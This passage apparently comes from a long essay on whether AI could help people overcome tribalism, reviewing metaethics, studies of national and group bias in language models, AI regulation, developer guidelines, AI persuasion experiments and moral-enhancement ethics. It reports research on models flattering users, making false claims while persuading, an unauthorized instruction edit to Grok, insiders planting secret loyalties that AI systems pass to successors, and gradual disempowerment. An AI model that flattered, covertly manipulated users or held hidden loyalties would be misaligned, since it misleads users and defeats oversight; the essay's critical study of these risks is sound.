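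Constructivists think that moral truths are the results of reasoning correctly from a practical point of view, much as the winner of an election is whoever the correct procedure selects. Christine Korsgaard, who follows Kant, argues that anyone who acts for reasons must value her own humanity, and therefore everyone else's. If she is right, a nationalist who despises foreigners contradicts himself, and a good enough Socratic assistant could show him the contradiction. This is probably the most hopeful view for anyone who wants to end tribalism by argument, but many philosophers doubt the step from valuing one's own humanity to valuing other people's. Sharon Street defends a version closer to Hume, in which a person's reasons depend on the values they start with, so a perfectly consistent nationalist would be making no mistake.

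Anti-realists deny that there are moral truths of either sort. Some think that moral judgments express attitudes, and others think that all such judgments are false. If they are right, a superintelligence could not truthfully tell the voter that her weight of 0.2 was an error. People might still come to agree because they have similar brains and needs, but nothing would guarantee it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect knowledge to resolve some moral disputes, but they doubt that even perfect knowledge would resolve them all. For example, legislators with opposed ideologies agreed to restrict leaded petrol once they knew that it damaged children's brains, because none of them wanted that.

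Yudkowsky tried to design coherent extrapolated volition so that nobody would have to settle metaethics first. If some moral argument would convince everyone who heard it with an open mind, the extrapolation would find it. If not, the AI would act on whatever agreement remained. He thought it quite unlikely that everyone would converge on a single theory. His procedure is still not neutral about metaethics, since a realist could object that idealized humanity might agree on something false.

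### The conditions of moral progress

People have become less tribal in some respects without any help from AI. Most countries have abolished slavery, and many have given equal rights to women and to racial minorities. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell tried to explain such changes in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). They argue that evolution gave people a flexible psychology that responds to signs of danger, rather than making them permanently tribal. People tend to develop narrow loyalties where strangers seem to bring violence, disease or competition for scarce resources. They can more safely question their group's customs and extend their concern to outsiders when life is safe and institutions work.

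On this theory, better arguments work only if people are secure enough to listen, as they were when moral reasoning helped to end slavery. The theory also explains why progress can reverse, since a politician can produce the same effects as real danger by persuading people that outsiders threaten them. In *Our Moral Fate* (2020), Buchanan develops the point and argues that people should learn which social conditions encourage tribalism and then change them.

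Daniel Hruschka and Joseph Henrich provided some independent support for this in 2013. They reported that people favoured their own group less in countries with more effective governments, and that government effectiveness explained the differences between countries better than rates of infectious disease did. Their data were correlational, so it may also be that less tribal people build better governments. The theory also fits some cases poorly. Britain, for example, abolished its slave trade in 1807, during a war with Napoleon. Buchanan and Powell could reply that the campaigners lived fairly secure lives, but if they can point to some form of security wherever progress happened, their theory is hard to test.

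If they are broadly right, an AI might do more to make people impartial by curing diseases and making governments work than by discussing ethics. The worst time to try moral persuasion would be during an arms race, when each country has real reasons to fear the other. A Socratic assistant would probably work best with people who already feel safe, who may need it least.

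## Whose interests and loyalties the AI would serve

An AI moral adviser could ask the voter every fair question and still serve someone else's interests, and so could an AI mediator between countries A and B. Most people who hope a superintelligence could help humanity overcome tribalism assume it would be impartial.

An AI did not evolve in tribes as humans did, but it can pick up group loyalty from people at several stages. People with loyalties wrote the text it learns from, and other people rate its answers during training. Its developer gives it instructions, and governments restrict what it may tell the public. Customers may then choose whichever competing AI agrees with them.

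### Loyalty in the training text

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. In much of that text, people praise their own groups and complain about others. *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of this the models pick up. Each of 77 models wrote 2,000 sentences beginning with "We are" or "They are", and a separate program classified them as positive, negative or neutral.

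Among the 56 models that could simply continue the phrase, the odds that a sentence was positive were 93% higher if it began with "We are" than with "They are", and the odds that it was negative were 115% higher if it began with "They are". For example, if 40% of a model's "They are" sentences were positive, about 56% of its "We are" sentences would be. In sentences that people had written on the web, the odds were 68% and 70% higher, respectively, and most of the models were about as biased as the human average.

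A model that continues "We are" imitates whoever might write such a sentence, perhaps a company describing its friendly staff, so the continuation doesn't mean that the model has a group of its own.

The bias depends heavily on the training text. When Hu and colleagues trained three families of older models further on posts by American Republicans and Democrats, the bias toward positive "We are" sentences rose from 86% to 361%, and the bias toward negative "They are" sentences rose from 83% to 550%. They then repeated the training on one small model after removing the positive sentences about "us" and the negative ones about "them", and the bias stayed at about its original level or fell below it. Whoever selects the text can therefore make a model more or less tribal. Models that developers had trained further to suit users' preferences also tended to be less biased. All 77 models date from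 2024 or earlier, so current ones may differ.

### Loyalty to the developer's country

After pre-training, developers train the model to answer questions in ways they approve of, partly by paying people to compare its answers. This post-training can reduce biases from the pre-training text but can also add new ones. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven small models before and after post-training, three from Western companies and four from Chinese ones. They described a conflict between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably. They also swapped the countries' roles and asked which had acted less justifiably, and kept only the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the answers were usually consistent.

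Before post-training, six of the seven models were close to neutral. The exception may have had some post-training before its release. Afterwards, all three Western models had moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models had moved towards it. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed the most, from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in China's favour.

Six models out of seven is only suggestive, since seven coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven one time in eight. Qwen was also the only model that ended up clearly favouring China. The paper's title blames people instead of data, but post-training uses data too. The experiment cannot show whether the change came from the people who rated the answers, company policy or an attempt to satisfy the authorities. Bladon and Bent also accept that the models may have had preferences before post-training that multiple-choice questions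 did not reveal.

The language of the question may also matter. The French model Mistral judged against France at odds of about 4 to 1 in English, but in its favour at about 3 to 2 in French. The English figure is unreliable, though, because the model gave very little probability to either permitted answer. Five of the seven models became more favourable to China when the question was in Chinese, but this could easily be chance. *Same question, different history* (2026) notes Maarten Buyl and colleagues' finding that a model's portrayal of contested public figures depends on both its maker and the language of the prompt.

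A developer can also change how a finished model behaves without more training, by editing the instructions it receives before each conversation. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects, and the company blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions. Users noticed almost at once because the edit was so clumsy, but they might not notice a subtler one.

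### How models weigh lives in different countries

Another way to look for national loyalty is to treat the AI like the voter and work out what weights it gives to people in different countries. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving a certain number of people in one country or a certain number in another. They used the choices to estimate the value *U* that a model placed on saving *N* people from a given country:

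*U* = *a* ln *N* + *b*

Here *a* and *b* are numbers that may differ between countries. Suppose *a* is 1 for both Japan and the United States, while *b* is 2.3 for Japan and 0 for the United States. Then saving one Japanese person is worth 2.3. Saving ten Americans is also worth 2.3, because ln 10 is about 2.3.

Mazeika and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o valued the lives of some nationalities over others at a rate of roughly ten to one, a steeper discount than the voter applies to foreigners. This isn't loyalty to the maker's country, since OpenAI is American and GPT-4o ranked American lives below Chinese ones and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones.

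These rates may reflect how the questions were asked more than the model's own preferences. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave GPT-4o similar choices about 11 countries. It again ranked some countries above others when it had to lean one way or the other, but when it could also answer "No preference", it did so every time. In other tests, changing the order or format of a survey's answer options often shifted models' responses by more than the typical difference between human respondents from different countries.

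That is a serious problem for the exchange rates, but it doesn't refute them. GPT-4o may have learned only that "No preference" is the acceptable answer, and an AI that allocates scarce medicine could not always give that answer. A better test is whether the rankings affect a model's other behavior.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tried this with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. All seven still ranked countries consistently. The researchers then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and translations, and told them that if their work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving people of a certain nationality. Some of these outcomes were ones the model had ranked high, and others were ones it had ranked low. AI judges that were not told which outcome was at stake preferred the work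 done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. When the researchers instead urged the models to do well, the judges preferred that work 76.8% of the time. So the models could do better work, but did not do it for the outcomes they ranked high.

A model's preferences can show in ways other than effort. Zhou and Ackerman mention related research in which models' preferences did match the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused. The voter also wants advice about where money should go.

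### American and Chinese models compared

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison so far, tested whether 12 American and 12 Chinese models would refuse requests for help with gaining power or reducing somebody else's, such as obtaining a licence that a competitor holds. It varied the nationality of the user and of the person or group on the other side.

The models were more willing to help others take power from Americans than the reverse, with about 16% lower odds of refusal. When nobody would lose power, they favoured Americans. They also resisted helping Chinese users take power from China's allies and from neutral countries. All of these differences were small. Refusal rates for requests by the American side against the Chinese side differed from those for the reverse by at most 1.7 percentage points.

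American and Chinese models leaned the same way, though with only 12 of each, the study could have missed a modest difference. Many models refused more often in some languages than in others, but these differences had little in common across models. Martorell and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. They also counted only refusals, so a model that helped both sides but did better work for one would have looked neutral.

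Smaller studies mostly find that a model's home country poorly predicts its values. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), none of the three models answered most like people in its own country. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that American and Chinese models had similar value profiles. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) is a partial exception. It reports some evidence that when sources in different languages conflict, models favour the dominant language of the place where they were developed. But models from both East and West were biased against Russian.

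These results can be reconciled with Bladon and Bent's, because a company may train a model to defend its country's air force without making it less willing to help a foreigner win a licence. Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models had more similar values, probably because they learn from much of the same text. If that trend continues, an American and a Chinese superintelligence might have more similar values than their governments do, and might make the same mistakes.

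They could share the mistake of treating the United States as the normal case. *Location Not Found* (2026) tested models in several languages and found that an average of 17.5% of answers gave the correct local fact but added American norms the question did not call for. Majorities behave this way, without hostility to anybody, when they take their own habits as the standard for a group they share with others.

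A model's home country probably matters most on subjects that the country's government cares about. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. The center may be biased because the US and China are rivals, but its finding is unsurprising given the rules that Chinese companies work under.

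### What governments require

China's interim rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. They require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion of the state, damages the country's image or undermines national unity.

A technical standard issued in February 2024 set out a test for compliance with these duties. Companies had to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of 1,000 had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions. It could refuse no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones, so a company could not pass by having it avoid every sensitive subject.

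The same interim rules ban the promotion of ethnic hatred and require companies to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief or nationality. A chatbot that followed them could discourage some kinds of tribalism while protecting official nationalism from criticism. For example, it might help neighbours from different ethnic groups get along, but it could not help a user think through the case for Taiwanese independence.

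The American order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", is much narrower and covers only the language models that federal agencies buy. These must be truthful and ideologically neutral, and developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company that doesn't comply can lose its contract and have to pay to remove its system. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma and gives no example from the political right, which makes it look less neutral than it requires the models to be. It also allows exceptions for national security systems, which are the most likely to affect relations with other countries.

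Some governments prefer to have their own models. Swiss public institutions released Apertus in 2025, Abu Dhabi's government funds the Falcon models, and Russia's largest bank, which the state controls, makes GigaChat. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) tested how GigaChat and three American and Chinese models assess historical events that two countries describe differently, and found clear political bias. A national model is not necessarily nationalist, since a small country may only want a system that knows its language and that no foreign company can switch off. But a government that owns a model can change its answers without passing a law.

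### What developers promise

Two leading American AI companies have published descriptions of how they want their models to behave. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude compares Claude's position to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people on every side. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, avoid loaded words and keep its own opinions on heated political issues to itself. It need not pretend that a question is open when the evidence is clear. It should not influence people in ways it would be uncomfortable revealing, and it should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately.

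OpenAI's Model Spec similarly tells the assistant not to steer users toward an agenda of its own, not to flatter people, and to take an objective point of view by default. Users may still ask it to argue for one side.

If companies kept to these rules, their models would be reasonably good at correcting false beliefs and mediating disputes. They would do less to change values, because they would withhold opinions such as that the voter's 0.2 is too low. Anthropic's constitution covers the company's general-use models, but Anthropic has said that some of its specialized models do not fully fit it, so an army's model could have different loyalties from a schoolteacher's.

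A company's own politics might also influence its models. According to Bayesian Investor, Wright worries that Anthropic's hostility toward China could lead it to train an AI with false beliefs about China's behavior. The reviewer is more concerned about the advice Anthropic gives the American government, and guesses that the company does not think about China in tribal terms when it trains models.

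### Whether users want an AI that takes their side

Wright expects customers to cause more trouble than developers. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, he argues that customers do not want a perfectly honest AI. A person who sends an AI to negotiate for him does not want it to admit that he has no other offers. People also enjoy hearing that they are right and their spouse is wrong, or that their nation is right and the other is wrong. Companies want people to spend more time with their products, so unless they are careful, they will sell what Wright calls tribalizing AIs.

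He is describing two different things here, loyalty and flattery. A good lawyer argues only her client's case in court but tells him in private when the other side has a point. An AI could be loyal in the same way, and users would have reason to pay for that private candour, since a client who misjudges his opponent negotiates badly. Flattery is the greater danger to the hope that AI could help people overcome tribalism, because it leaves the user's view of the other side as wrong as before or makes it worse.

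There is good evidence that people like flattery from AI. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it praised users excessively. The company said it had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have contributed to the problem. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported the same year that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments, participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering AI became more convinced they were right and less willing to make up. They also trusted that AI more and were more willing to use it again.

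Steve Rathje and colleagues found much the same with politics in 2025, in three experiments with 3,285 participants. Brief conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable chatbot and thought it was unbiased, but thought the challenging one was very biased. If customers judge fairness this way, a company that tries to sell a fair AI may end up selling one that agrees with them.

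An AI can also adapt to the user's nation. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), three models gave less individualist answers when the user named a country, by 0.55 to 1.21 standard deviations. The named country had the strongest influence on all three, although Claude moved further when the prompt was also in the user's own language. In the study, "sycophancy to stated identity" means adapting to who users claim to be, regardless of the language they write in. Some of this may be ordinary courtesy, since good advice about caring for an elderly parent differs between Sweden and India. But an AI that adjusts to national values in this way might also adjust to national grudges.

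There is a commercial case for Bayesian Investor's more hopeful view of AI companies, since a company that wants both Democrats and Republicans as customers has to avoid offending either. Companies do seem to compete on even-handedness. In November 2025, Anthropic published a test that compared how models handled matching requests from opposite sides of American politics. It rated Claude Sonnet 4.5 as even-handed in 94% of cases, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97%, GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%. A Claude model did the grading, but Anthropic did publish a result in which a competitor scored higher. American newspapers are a precedent, since they became much less partisan between 1870 and 1920 as they looked for more readers.

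However, a newspaper printed the same edition for all its readers, while a chatbot can write a different answer for every user. A company can therefore please both Democrats and Republicans by having its chatbot agree with each in private. Wanting to serve everybody gives the company a reason not to take sides in public, but not necessarily a reason to have its chatbot tell a Democrat something good about Republicans. A chatbot's general positions can easily differ from what it tells individual users, as in Maier and colleagues' charity experiment, where the model was much more generous in principle than in its advice to users.

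The commercial incentive to be fair is also weaker between countries than within them. An American company may lose Republican customers if its model is unfair to Republicans, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their products in mainland China, so they have no customers there to lose if their models are unfair to China. Chinese chatbots, meanwhile, have to satisfy Chinese censors.

Wright does not think flattery is inevitable, since people might choose a more candid AI for the sake of a harmonious marriage. He also imagines churches, charities and other groups endorsing particular models, which could reward companies for building calmer ones. But he admits that a group might instead endorse a model that tells its members they are right and everyone else is wrong.

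### One controller or many

If one state controlled the only superintelligence, the AI could correct false beliefs that the state's citizens held about each other while leaving any that suited the government, such as an exaggerated fear of a neighbouring country. Foreigners would have good reason to doubt anything it told them, however accurate. It might still keep the peace by being too strong to resist, but as with any singleton, other nations would depend on its owner's promises. Their people might also end up loyal to the owner's nation instead of their own.

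A company that owned the AI would still have to obey the government where it is based, even if it profited from selling to many countries. Very few people would need to cooperate to change its model's instructions. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned in a 2025 report, *AI-Enabled Coups*, that insiders could give AI systems a secret loyalty to one person or a small group, and that these systems might pass the loyalty on to later systems they help build. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders. An obedient AI that could do their jobs would let a dictator act without their cooperation.

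Anthropic wants Claude to refuse such orders, as those soldiers and officials sometimes did, but current models are an inconsistent safeguard. In Martorell and colleagues' tests, models refused on average only 23.6% of requests to gain power at someone else's expense, or 41.3% when a whole society would lose out. Many of the requests were fairly innocent, so refusing more of them would not always have been better. But average refusal rates ranged from about 1% to 35% between models, and someone planning a coup would choose a model that rarely refuses.

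If superintelligent AIs had many controllers, no single loyalty would dominate. People could compare the answers of rival systems, and one country's AI might provide information that another's had left out. The risk is that each nation, party and church would have its own AI to argue its case. Two such AIs could still negotiate a deal when both sides wanted one, but most users would hear only their own side's case, argued better than ever before.

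Wright favours some global coordination, with no more centralization of power than is needed to control the technology. In Rozenshtein and Wright's conversation, he prefers "global governance" to "world government", and the two also discuss the dangers of concentrating AI power within a country. An AI mediator built on this principle might be controlled jointly by several rivals. Each could inspect its training and instructions and block changes to them, so the system would probably keep to tasks that all of them accepted, such as checking facts, drafting agreements and verifying compliance. It would have little freedom to try to change anyone's values, and a government could still keep it away from its citizens.

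The International Atomic Energy Agency is a partial precedent for a shared superintelligence. Its inspectors come from many countries, and a state can reject a particular inspector without rejecting inspection altogether. But the United States and the Soviet Union both supported the agency partly because it helped keep nuclear weapons away from other countries. A shared superintelligence would require the two leading AI powers to give up an advantage over each other while each is still trying to build superintelligence first.

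## Whether an AI should try to change people's values

Even if rival countries controlled an AI fairly and asked it to make their citizens less nationalistic, it is not obvious that the AI should agree. The better the AI is at persuasion, the more this question matters. Current systems already persuade people in writing better than experts do, though most of the effect wears off.

### How persuasive AI already is

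*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged written messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The persuader was either an AI or a person, and the researchers did not tell participants which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

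Fifty-six elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues they expected to argue best, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI beat them by 4.6 points. It also beat the best performers in a persuasion tournament by 5.6 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and ordinary members of the public by 8.2. Forty-three of the debaters then practised with the AI for eight hours, but they still finished 4.1 points behind it.

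In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and reply length, it did no better than the coached debaters. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when slowed down. Participants could rarely tell which claims were false, and false claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones.

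An earlier project found a conflict between persuasion and accuracy. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how well 19 language models could persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Models were most persuasive when told to offer facts and evidence, but many of the claims they then made were wrong. Under that instruction, 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of methods moved opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, and about 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

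The falsehoods probably did not make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. So a truthful AI could be very persuasive, but a developer who trains an AI only to persuade may end up with one that is less accurate.

These results give only a rough idea of what a superintelligence could do. In the 2025 experiments, a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with about 1.6 points more persuasion, so a thousandfold increase would add about 5 points if the trend continued. A superintelligence might discover much better methods, or there might be a limit to how far any argument can move people. Selecting its replies for persuasiveness made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, so governments may not need a superintelligence to attempt mass persuasion.

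Opinions about policies are also easier to change than values, because someone may support a policy just after learning that it costs less than he thought. Models told to appeal to participants' moral values were less persuasive than models simply told to be persuasive. In the 2026 project, when Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A government that wanted a lasting change would need to keep people talking to the AI.

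### The case for intervening

Moral enhancement is the use of technology to improve people's moral motives or judgment. The philosophers Persson and Savulescu argue in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011) that humanity urgently needs it. They think human moral psychology evolved in societies small enough for everyone to know everyone else, so people's sense of justice mostly stops at the edge of their group. This was less dangerous when people had only simple weapons. Now a few states can destroy the world with nuclear weapons, and Persson and Savulescu expect that perhaps millions of people will gain similar power this century through biological weapons and other technologies.

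Persson and Savulescu add that harming people is easier than helping them. Any driver could kill several people by steering into a crowd, but few drivers ever get the chance to save as many. A small number of malicious people can therefore do damage that many kind people cannot undo. Education has improved morals only slowly since Confucius and Socrates, so they want research into drugs and genetic methods as well. They say they would accept any means that worked, which would presumably include persuasion by an AI.

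A calculation shows both the force of this argument and a problem with it. Suppose 1,000 people could each cause a global catastrophe, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so in any year. The yearly risk is about 1%. If a million people had that power, a catastrophe would be almost certain within a year. If moral enhancement halved each person's chance of causing one, the yearly risk would still be above 99%. Bringing it back to 1% would require making each person about a thousand times less likely to cause a catastrophe. Making the public somewhat kinder would not be enough, and the most dangerous people would be the least likely to talk to a moral adviser. Keeping weapons that could cause a catastrophe out of people's hands looks more promising.

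The argument works better for wars between states. Leaders often need public support to fight, so making millions of people slightly less hostile would help prevent war. But two countries could still go to war over a promise that neither could enforce, however kind their citizens were.

Another argument for intervening is that people's values are never free of outside influence. French schools in the late nineteenth century taught the children of peasants to think of themselves as French. Chinese provinces introduced a new curriculum at different times, and in 2017 Davide Cantoni and colleagues reported that students who studied it trusted government officials more and free markets less. David Yanagizawa-Drott estimated in 2014 that hate broadcasts on the radio accounted for about a tenth of participation in the 1994 Rwandan genocide. In 2009, Elizabeth Levy Paluck reported that a radio soap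 opera about reconciliation had changed what Rwandan listeners thought other people found acceptable, though not their personal beliefs.

An AI that refuses to influence people's values leaves that influence to schools, broadcasters and politicians, some of whom want people to hate each other. This is a good reason for an AI to answer propaganda. It is a weaker reason to let an AI do whatever a ministry of education does, because parents and historians can read a textbook and complain about it, but nobody can read a billion private conversations.

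In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) offer a way to check whether people oppose a change only because they are attached to how things are. They describe an experiment in which students were randomly given a mug or a chocolate bar and could then swap. About 90% kept what they had, although roughly half should have preferred the other gift. To detect this bias in an argument against raising something, such as human intelligence, they ask whether lowering it would be good. Anyone who thinks both changes would be bad should explain why the present level is the best.

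Somebody who opposes an AI that weakens national loyalty should therefore say whether strengthening it would be good. If she says no, she needs a reason to think people are now about as loyal as they should be. That would be a strange coincidence, especially since loyalty varies so much between countries. But she might answer that each country's laws and welfare system have grown up around its present level of loyalty, so a sudden change in either direction would do damage. Bostrom and Ord accept that defenders of the status quo can often meet this challenge, according to a quotation in *reversal test*, an entry on the forum LessWrong.

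The test also deals only with consequences, and the paper that introduces it leaves open whether some ways of producing good consequences are wrong. A person can consistently believe both that the world would be better with less nationalism and that no AI should bring this about secretly.

### Manipulation and the freedom to do wrong

On one common view, an influence is manipulative if it bypasses a person's judgment instead of informing it. An AI that waited until a user was lonely to change how he felt about foreigners would be manipulating him, whether it made him fear them or love them. Defenders of AI persuasion can reply that giving someone true and relevant reasons isn't manipulation, and that it would be condescending to protect adults from argument.

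This is right in principle, but the speed of AI makes it harder to apply. Making 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation means making about one every 23 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may have left people less chance to think of objections. To help users judge for themselves, an AI could slow down and make fewer claims. It would be less persuasive, but still about as persuasive as a coached debating champion.

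In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, the bioethicist Harris (2010) worries more about freedom. He quotes Milton's God, who made human beings "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall", and argues that nobody deserves credit for doing good if they could not have done wrong. But he is not against moral improvement. He thinks racial prejudice usually rests on false beliefs, and that education, public disapproval and law have greatly reduced racism over the past century. He would probably have little objection to an AI that taught people about their neighbours and left them free to choose how to act.

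Persson and Savulescu reply that people who became kinder would act for the same reasons as people already kind, and that nobody thinks kind people are less free. They also doubt that knowledge is enough, because someone can realize that racism is false and still react with fear to a stranger. *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, another reply to Harris, points out that people capable of being moral often give in to temptation, so moral enhancement still has a role.

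In a later paper, *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), Persson and Savulescu defend a thought experiment much closer to superintelligence. A computer called the God Machine monitors everybody's thoughts. If someone is about to commit murder, torture or rape, the machine changes his mind without his noticing, and otherwise it leaves people alone. Harris finds this horrific and compares it to slavery. Persson and Savulescu answer that the machine would take away only a little freedom, as laws do, and that sparing the victims is worth far more than the freedom to torture them.

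Their answer is quite convincing for murder, but it does not apply to most tribalism. A man who dislikes foreigners and votes for a party that wants fewer of them is not about to commit an atrocity. A machine that prevented only atrocities would leave him as he was, and one that went further would need a different justification. The machine might not improve anyone's character either. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* observes that a person who loses only the freedom to act may keep his immoral motives. If someone switched off the God Machine, the old hatreds might return, as they did in Yugoslavia when the government lost control.

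### Consent and the risk of error

A person can agree to let an AI challenge her values, much as she might agree to see a therapist, but a society cannot agree as a whole because some people will always object. Democracies normally settle such disagreements by voting, but this works less well for values than for taxes. Someone who loses a vote on taxes keeps her opinion and can campaign to reverse the result. If the majority votes to have an AI change her opinion, and the AI succeeds, she will no longer want to campaign.

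Societies have changed their values for the better without everyone's consent. Campaigners turned the British public against slavery without the slave owners' permission, but they argued in public, where the slave owners could answer them. An AI that argued in public and could be answered would need less consent than one that tried to change people's values in private.

The AI might also be wrong about which values are better. In the early twentieth century many leading scientists supported eugenics, and under American eugenic laws doctors eventually sterilized more than 60,000 people. An AI that had learned its values from the experts of 1920 might have spread eugenics around the world. A superintelligence might reason better than the people it learned from, and people make terrible moral mistakes on their own, but when everyone takes advice from one AI, they all make the same mistakes.

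The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 shows how an AI could make a group's moral judgment worse by giving everyone the same advice. Suppose a moral question has a right answer, and 101 people each have a 60% chance of finding it independently. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all instead follow the advice of an AI that is right 90% of the time, each person will be right more often, but the majority will be wrong 10% of the time instead of 2%. Real people's judgments are not independent, since people grow up with the same prejudices, so the loss would usually be smaller. An AI could reduce this danger by helping people find weaknesses in their own reasoning without telling them its conclusion.

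Mistakes are worse if nobody can correct them. Value lock-in happens when one set of values becomes so entrenched that later generations cannot revise it. In the past, values have changed partly because old people died and young people questioned what they had learned, but an AI could teach the same values to every generation. Its developers might also train later versions on text that people wrote under its influence, and mistake the AI's opinions for independent evidence of what people think.

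In 2025, Tianyi Qiu and colleagues looked for such a loop in records of people's conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. They found that the conversations suddenly became less diverse after new versions came out, and stayed that way. This fits their hypothesis, though changes in who used the models, and for what, might also explain it.

Persson and Savulescu would lock in some values deliberately. They suggest that an elected assembly could review what the God Machine prevents, but that some acts, such as torturing innocent people, should stay forbidden for ever. The machine would interfere if members of the assembly were about to decide otherwise. Few people would regret a permanent ban on torture, but a rule about national loyalty that deserves the same protection is much harder to think of.

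Refusing to use AI to overcome tribalism would not prevent people's values from being locked in, because several governments might each use their own AI to make their citizens permanently loyal. It is therefore important to preserve people's ability to change their minds, for example by letting them consult rival AI systems and keeping records of how each system has tried to influence them.

### What could happen to culture

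AI may make cultures more alike even if nobody intends it. In a 2025 experiment, Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha asked 118 Indians and Americans to write about topics such as their favourite food and festival, and gave some of them an AI that suggested words. The suggestions pushed the Indians' writing toward Western styles. The same year, Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The answers formed two main clusters, a large one that described time as a river and a smaller one that described it as a weaver. The unnecessary American norms reported in *Location Not Found* are another example.

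These studies measured writing and facts, but do not show that people's values are converging. Even if values did converge, the world could lose much of its variety without becoming less tribal. Serbs and Croats speak closely related forms of the same language, and they fought a war in the 1990s. Tajfel's participants favoured their own groups even when the differences between groups were smaller than that. On the other hand, people have always borrowed from other cultures, often gladly, and better models might learn to help an Indian writer sound more like herself.

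Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a deeper threat to culture as part of what they call gradual disempowerment. In their scenario, people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, without any AI suddenly seizing power, as AI takes over the work and thinking that these used to need from people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum reply, singles out their point that cultures have so far had to keep people alive and productive because they depended on people's work, and that this constraint disappears if AI does the work.

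A country that sent all its young people to die for its honour used to run out of soldiers and workers, which put some limit on the damage its nationalism could do. If machines did the fighting and farming, and AI systems wrote the speeches and songs, national hatred could continue long after it had stopped serving the nation. The old limit was never strict, though, because cultures kept slavery and frequent war for thousands of years.

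*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that disempowerment starts in culture, because it gives people the values they use to govern everything else. It says social media algorithms have already radicalized politics on a large scale, but the evidence is more mixed. In experiments during the 2020 American election, putting Facebook and Instagram users on a chronological feed for three months did not measurably change how polarized they were, though Piccardi and colleagues found small effects on X.

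*Who's in Charge* (2026) expects people to compete first against teams of humans and AI assistants. For instance, newspapers might let AI draft their columns because it is faster, and end up printing opinions that their own journalists would not have reached. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. The forum reply objects that they also depend on AI being misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals people do not share. If each person's AI served that person, it could warn her about what was happening, but the warning might not help much if she could do nothing about it alone. For example, a newspaper that gave up AI might lose its readers to one that had not.

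All of this counts somewhat against even a well-meant campaign by AI to make people less tribal. If it succeeded, people would have better values but rely more on AI to supply them.

### What loyalty is good for

Group loyalty also supports things that most people want to keep, such as belonging. In 2013, Tegan Cruwys and colleagues reported that people with a history of depression who belonged to no groups were 24% less likely to relapse if they joined one, and 63% less likely if they joined three. People who were already recovering may have found it easier to join, so joining may not explain the whole difference. Loyalty also leads people to help each other without expecting payment, as immigrants often do for newcomers from the same country.

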